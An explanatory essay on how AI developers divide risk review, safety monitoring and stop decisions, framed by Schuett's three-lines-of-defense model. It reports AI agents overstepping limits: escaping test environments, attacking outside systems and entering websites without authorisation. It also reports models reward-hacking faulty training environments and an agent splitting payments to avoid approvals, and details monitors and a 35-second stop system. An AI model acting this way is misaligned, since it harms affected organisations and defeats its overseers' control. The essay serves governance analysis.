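*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft could divide responsibility for managing risks from AI. Schuett put research leads and product managers in the first line, where an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist would have ultimate responsibility. The second line consisted of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, under a chief risk officer. The third was internal audit, which he expected most research labs would have to create.

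Schuett thought companies should generally not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. For example, a researcher who studies deception in models may not think it is her job to ask whether a release should go ahead. Yet developers now rely heavily on their safety staff to review models.

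He also counted a legal team as second line only if it supports others and has no power to decide. This definition is narrower than banking practice, since under the 2011 US guidance, control staff were supposed to be able to restrict a model's use.

Schuett wrote that, judging by public documents, neither the large technology companies nor the labs had adopted the three lines in 2022. He found no high-quality study showing that the model reduces risk in any industry, and he described his own arguments as mostly theoretical. He repeated a warning from earlier research that a second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

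### Who reviews a model and who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the rules for dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

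The invoice company would call this an advice-only arrangement. The group's members are also leaders within OpenAI, so some may be reviewing their own teams' work.

OpenAI's board has more power, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release under the Delaware attorney general's statement of October 2025, which let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. But as Schuett points out, non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The committee could therefore settle a dispute about a model only if somebody inside the company brought it to the committee.

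Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published documents, including regular Risk Reports and the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy that require many departments to work together.

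Outsiders have reviewed parts of those reports. METR (2026) examined a section of the February report on the risks of AI automating Anthropic's own research. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Bank regulators wanted this kind of evidence of validators' influence, though METR challenged a written argument, not an agent in operation.

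Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability went to internal councils for approval. These councils have more power than advisory ones, but they are still part of the company whose plans they approve. Google also joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so it could assess the danger from agents working inside the companies.

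### Two pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

OpenAI held back its own work three times in August and September 2026, after pausing a model built for long tasks in July.

The first occasion was a slowdown in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, attributes it to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on hold until 28 August.

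The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI's rules gave its leadership the decision to slow down, but public accounts don't reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group had asked for it.

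In September a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited access to the internet, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says that its own monitor, a second AI model that watches the one in training, detected the contact. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) links the same pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. It is unclear from the public record how much each of these contributed to the pause.

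At the end of September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont reports that the company's own researchers had voiced security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained that developers deliberately train such systems not to give up, so a system that meets an obstacle may find a workaround nobody wanted. The invoice agent did something similar when it split large payments to avoid slow approvals.

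Of the three decisions, the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like the result of effective challenge, since it followed staff objections. But Beaumont doesn't report whether the researchers who objected had helped to build the model, who they reported to, or how the company had defined the bar. If they were the model's own developers, the episode shows a conscientious first line, which is valuable but doesn't protect the company when developers are too confident.

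Much about the wider pattern also remains private. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has yet tested the state's claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. On 16 September, OpenAI had promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. According to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent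 researchers found them.

### A switch that works in 35 seconds

OpenAI now has a single system for stopping models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider explains that each job has its own identifier, and that the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores permissions. If Control Room fails, models stop until it recovers.

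With a 35-second delay, the invoice agent would make two or three more payments, far fewer than the 44 in the company's practice drill. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitor decides to stop the job. A faster switch would have changed little in July's attack, which lasted about two and a half days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the job is safe to run. This requirement resembles a second line's control over new releases, but its independence depends on who approves the case. A research team that approved its own case would be like the operators who propose their agent's risk tier, with nobody checking their proposal. Similarly, research staff can own and maintain the off switch without weakening review, provided that someone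 outside the project can use it and the project's leader can't simply turn the model back on.

### Anthropic's flagged training environments

Anthropic began looking for its own incidents because a competitor had disclosed one. On 30 July it reported that its models had entered real computer systems without permission three times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for testing, and that an outside partner's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

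The earliest of the three incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a later assessment, Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

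The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A training environment is a simulated task with a scoring rule. If the rule is faulty, a model can score well by cheating, and it may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic used automated monitors to find such faults and human reviewers to judge the flagged cases. By spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than the reviewers could examine them. For about a month starting in April, the company froze all changes to the environments it used for training, and it rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems.

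The rebuilt process comes closest to a second line of any in these accounts. Environments now have to meet an agreed specification. Teams had to repair the faulty environments they owned, and each had to pass a new review before returning to training. US medicines law similarly separates production staff from the quality unit.

But Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed or whether they came from the teams that owned the environments. Ownership matters because a team in a hurry has a reason to dismiss flags on its own environment. An outsider could check for wrongful dismissals by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing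 the first verdict.

Wrongly dismissing a flag about a training environment can have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it knew models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. None of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment used far more faulty environments than a few dismissed flags would let through, and Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in training explains every failure.

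A different gap lasted longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover these contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report, where it also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had first released models with these filters in May 2025, so the gap existed from the start. A reviewer who sent a forbidden test request through each route to the model would probably have found it in the first week.

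### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

The company changed this voluntary rule on its own, and no incident prompted the change. Its best defence is that a developer who stops alone may let a less careful rival take over. WBOI quotes Toner as saying the leading companies are in a race, each with a competitor "breathing down their neck". In August, Anthropic argued that an industry-wide slowdown needs coordination between companies and governments that outsiders can verify.

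Even so, the new condition is hard to enforce. Outsiders can't easily measure a company's lead because it depends on unreleased models at several rivals. The company that wanted more freedom from the rule could also rewrite it, the same arrangement the Columbia investigators had objected to at NASA.

The evidence since February is mixed. Anthropic froze its training environments in April and paused some of its work in the summer, without any pledge requiring it to. In April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. These steps suggest that safety staff can have a lot of influence when senior managers agree with them. It is less clear what would happen if safety staff wanted to stop a flagship model and the chief executive disagreed.

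### Outside evaluators with desks inside

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access close to that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. By mid-November the two companies had made these arrangements, among others.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Staff and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
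| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models; staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | Not stated | One training run at first; narrower than METR's own proposal |
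| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires the company's evaluators to be expert and independent, which excludes anyone who holds Anthropic shares. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological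 weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. The METR team inside Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research explains in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such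 limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised, and he thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work for OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

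### How close reviewers should sit

Developers have a strong case for on-site reviewers. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Developers also can't publish everything a critic would need, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

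Evaluators make a similar argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and they can't show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model or how staff respond to a warning.

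Critics reply that the developer still controls too much of the review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves research team members and chooses which staff they may speak to, and that the terms vary by evaluator. A bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide whether they can return, even if they anger it. METR acknowledged in August that concern about future invitations had influenced how it wrote its report.

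The number of evaluators is a separate problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If each transcript took an hour to read, six people would need 25 full working days to read those of the 1,200 agents in July's incident. They can read a sample or use AI models to read for them, but both methods have the weaknesses that the invoice company's assurance team faces. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

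The critics object to who holds power over the reviewers, and moving the reviewers farther away wouldn't resolve that objection. As with the invoice company's embedded reviewer, independence depends more on who controls the reviewers' pay, access and departure than on their distance from the company. By that measure, METR is more independent at Anthropic than Apollo is at OpenAI, but both depend on an invitation that the company can decline to renew.

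Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely affect development decisions. Evaluators who can publish do have influence, particularly over a company that faces lawsuits and regulators. But publication comes after the work, often months later, and none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run. Evaluators do some of the reading and testing that a second line does, but the developer keeps the power to restrict a model.

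Schuett reached a similar conclusion about outside auditors in 2022. He thought that they might lack context, that companies might withhold sensitive information from them, and that audits usually cover a single point in time. He therefore recommended outside auditors as a complement to internal audit, not a replacement. Embedding them in the company addresses the first concern fairly well and the second in part.

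### What the White House accord and new laws add

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its four evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord.

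In terms of the three lines model, the accord provides for first-line controls, with an outside auditor and a board committee above them. It doesn't clearly provide for a second line of staff who can challenge a project from day to day, though a company could set one up as part of its internal controls. The accord is also voluntary, so a signatory wouldn't break the law by appointing a lenient auditor or an inattentive committee.

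Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. According to Hindustan Times, some members of Congress have also proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. When the law requires an audit, it doesn't depend on the developer's invitation, and the developer can't avoid it by ending a contract.

A yearly audit is too slow to catch agents that attack another company within days, but it can examine whether the developer's own reviewers would catch them. An auditor could ask for every flag that reviewers dismissed, every safety case that a project team approved for itself and every stop that a manager reversed, then check a sample against the agents' traces. Outsiders now learn about these decisions mainly when the developer chooses to disclose them.
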